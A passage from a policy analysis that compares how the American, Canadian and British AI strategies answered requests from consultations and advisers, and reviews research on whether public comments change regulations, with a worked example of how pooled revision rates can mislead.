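The November rule also resembles the institute's request that cloud providers report their sales to Chinese entities. The plan does not include that request, so a checker who read only the plan would have recorded it as ignored, although BIS pursued much the same goal sixteen months later.

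The plan endorses open models and leaves the decision to release one to its developer. It then recommends five actions, only one of which mentions open models. Under that one, a Commerce Department agency would bring interested parties together to promote the models' use by small and medium-sized businesses. Three of the others would give academics and start-ups more computing power, partly through NAIRR, and the remaining one is a new research strategy. The plan does not include the prizes and free hosting that IFP proposed.

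The administration has kept to the principle. Its voluntary framework of August 2026 does not restrict open models after release. But it seems to have given less practical support than supporters wanted, since in November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees were still recommending a national open-weight initiative with public compute.

| Request | Action Plan, July 2025 | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
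|---|---|---|---|
| Faster visas for top researchers | Nothing | New fees, which courts have partly blocked | Ignored, then reversed |
| Location checks on exported chips | An instruction to explore them | Licensing relies mainly on tests and customer checks | Adopted as a study |
| Support for open models | An endorsement and one specific action | No restriction after release; House chairmen still want a national initiative | Adopted in principle |

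The gap between evidence and policy appears largest for the request on visas. The submissions were detailed, and most of the proposals needed no new law, but they failed because they conflicted with the president's immigration policy. This suggests that good evidence had little effect where the administration had already decided.

### Canada's strategy

The Government of Canada published its summary of the replies in February 2026 and the strategy, "AI for All", four months later. "AI for All" marks many of the older commitments as such, which makes it easier to see what is new.

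| Subject | What respondents and the task force wanted | New in the strategy | Already announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | Better pay, fellowships, faster immigration, stronger national institutes | Research chairs up from 130 to nearly 200; a wider fast-track visa stream; $130 million to help the institutes commercialise research | A $1.7 billion talent strategy in Budget 2025 |
| Compute | Canadian-controlled facilities, with private partners sharing the cost | $700 million more for the Compute Access Fund; a public supercomputer by 2031; partnerships for large data centres | More than $2 billion for AI compute |
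| Sovereignty | Canadian ownership of data and intellectual property; capital for growing companies | A $500 million growth fund that may take stakes in companies; an expanded alliance with other countries | The alliance itself, formed with Germany in February 2026; $1.75 billion for venture capital |

The new items with a stated amount total C$1.33 billion and the older ones at least C$5.45 billion, about four times as much. The comparison is rough because the talent and venture capital programmes also cover fields other than AI. Even so, adding up every figure in these parts of the strategy would greatly overstate what the consultation could have changed.

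The supercomputer is hard to classify because the Government of Canada gives no price for it and does not say whether the $2 billion already committed will help pay for it. The data centres are also uncertain. Companies have proposed 850 megawatts of capacity by 2030, about 15% of the 5,500 megawatts that Canada's commercial users will need, according to an estimate cited by officials. Officials expect foreign cloud companies to supply much of the rest.

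The strategy closely matches the requests on all three subjects, but most of this would probably have happened without a consultation. Canada has funded research chairs since 2017, and ministers had already chosen sovereign infrastructure as a goal. Matches on specific details are better evidence of influence. For example, respondents proposed a sovereign wealth fund with a venture capital arm, and under the strategy Canada's recently announced fund can support emerging national champions. The task force wanted the government to be an early customer for Canadian AI companies, and the government promises this in the strategy. Both ideas are common in industrial policy, so officials could have found them elsewhere.

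Critics of AI got less of what they asked for. Respondents had wanted risk-based certification, independent audits, strict liability laws and penalties for companies that broke the rules. The strategy includes a certification programme for trustworthy products that appears to be voluntary, $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and bills on privacy and online safety. It has no AI-specific liability law or compulsory audits. Artists had wanted companies to get their consent and pay them before using their work, but the strategy instead offers a $50 million programme to help creators use AI "on their own terms".

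Many respondents had also warned of an AI bubble and urged a cautious approach to adoption. The strategy instead aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Solomon's word "prudent" fairly describes the spending on safety, but a fivefold rise in adoption in eight years goes against the caution these respondents urged.

### Britain after one year

Britain's plan came from an adviser, Matt Clifford, not a public consultation, but it is easier to follow up because its 50 recommendations are numbered. The government agreed to 47 of them at the outset, according to *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. It partly agreed to the other three or was already consulting on them.

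In January 2026 the UK government reported that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 recommendations. It also runs a dashboard where anyone can look up each action. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) pointed out that progress was slower on regulation, where ministers had met only half of the recommendations.

Ministers assessed their own work, and a commitment can be modest even when it is met. For example, the UK government counts the designation of five AI Growth Zones among its achievements, but lists the move "from designation to delivery" as work still to do. The table separates designation from delivery.

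| Subject | Done by January 2026 | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| Public compute | The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has run since July 2025 | Six times the capacity at Cambridge by spring 2026; a twentyfold national increase by 2030 |
| Growth Zones | Five zones designated, with £28.2 billion of investment attributed to them | The data centres themselves, and a few more zones |
| Talent | More than 100 technical staff at the AI Security Institute | Refunds of visa fees; undergraduate scholarships for up to 350 students at first and 900 a year later |
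| British AI companies | Free compute for some start-ups and researchers; £8 million for a drug-discovery dataset | The next phase of the Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million, from April 2026 |

The Sovereign AI Unit did begin its new phase in April, but the promise on compute will take much longer to test. The UK government put the country's AI compute at 2 exaflops in 2024 and 21 in 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). The target for 2030 is 420, which is twenty times the 2025 figure, so the promised twentyfold increase seems to start from a total that already includes Isambard-AI. Ministers nevertheless present the machine as progress towards that increase. On these figures, Britain had 5% of its target capacity in 2025 and would have to increase it by about 80% a year for five years to reach the target.

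Clifford's influence is as hard to establish as any respondent's. Ministers chose him, asked him for a plan and accepted almost all of it, as one would expect if they already largely agreed with him.

### What research on rules suggests

The best research on whether comments matter concerns American regulations, where officials must do more to justify ignoring them. An agency making a rule must normally publish a proposal, invite comments, consider them and respond to the significant ones, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). Courts can strike down a rule if the agency disregarded the record. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that this duty to respond makes decisions more careful and better informed and promotes public trust.

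The White House has no such duty for an action plan. It could leave more than 8,000 letters about copyright unanswered without breaking any law, and respondents had no grounds to sue. Without the written replies that an agency gives to comments on a rule, they have to infer the answers from the plan's text.

Even when agencies must reply to comments, they often do so without changing the policy. The political scientist Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. As Tran and colleagues report, he found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love concludes that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy. A government's list of the groups it heard from is therefore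 poor evidence that it followed their advice.

*When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised, a somewhat higher figure. They did so more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer wording, and significantly less often when the request was substantive. The other study starts from the agencies' citations rather than the commenters' issues, but both imply that most substantive requests fail.

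Early studies of public comments found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, which drew on more data, found that they did, and also that agencies respond to the number and content of comments. Influence can also come after the public has finished commenting. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee studied more than 1,500 regulations reviewed by the president's budget office. Lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the regulations, and changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied.

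These findings may not carry over fully to action plans. Officials writing a plan have no legal record to defend, so they can ignore comments more easily, but they can also take up a new idea without justifying it. The advantage of well-resourced groups probably carries over, since it rests on staff, expertise and access. The American plan is consistent with that, because organisations got several of their main requests and individuals did not get theirs. But we would expect the same result if the administration had already agreed with business before the consultation.

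Comparisons of revision rates can easily mislead, as Fan and Yao (2026) show in *Who Gets Heeded?*. They split rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency into 12,243 separate obligations, such as a deadline or a limit on emissions, and matched comments to each. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. But when obligations within the same rule were compared, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

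Suppose Valdria's officials ignore the comments on two rules, each with 100 obligations. They revise 80% of the obligations in the controversial rule and 30% in the routine one. Commenters address 60 obligations in the controversial rule and 10 in the routine one.

| | Controversial rule | Routine rule | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised, with comments | 48 of 60 | 3 of 10 | 51 of 70 (73%) |
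| Revised, without comments | 32 of 40 | 27 of 90 | 59 of 130 (45%) |

Comments had no effect at all, but the pooled figures make them appear to raise the chance of a revision by 28 percentage points, because people wrote more about the rule that officials were going to rewrite anyway. Data centres and chip exports may be similar cases in AI policy, since governments were already working on them and companies had much to write about them.

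Fan and Yao also found that most revisions fell on obligations that no commenter had addressed. The equivalent check on an action plan is to look for measures that hardly anybody requested. The American plan has several, including the review of the Federal Trade Commission's past AI investigations and the instruction to consider a state's AI laws before giving it federal money. Officials evidently had many ideas of their own, which makes it more likely that they would have thought of some of the requested measures anyway.
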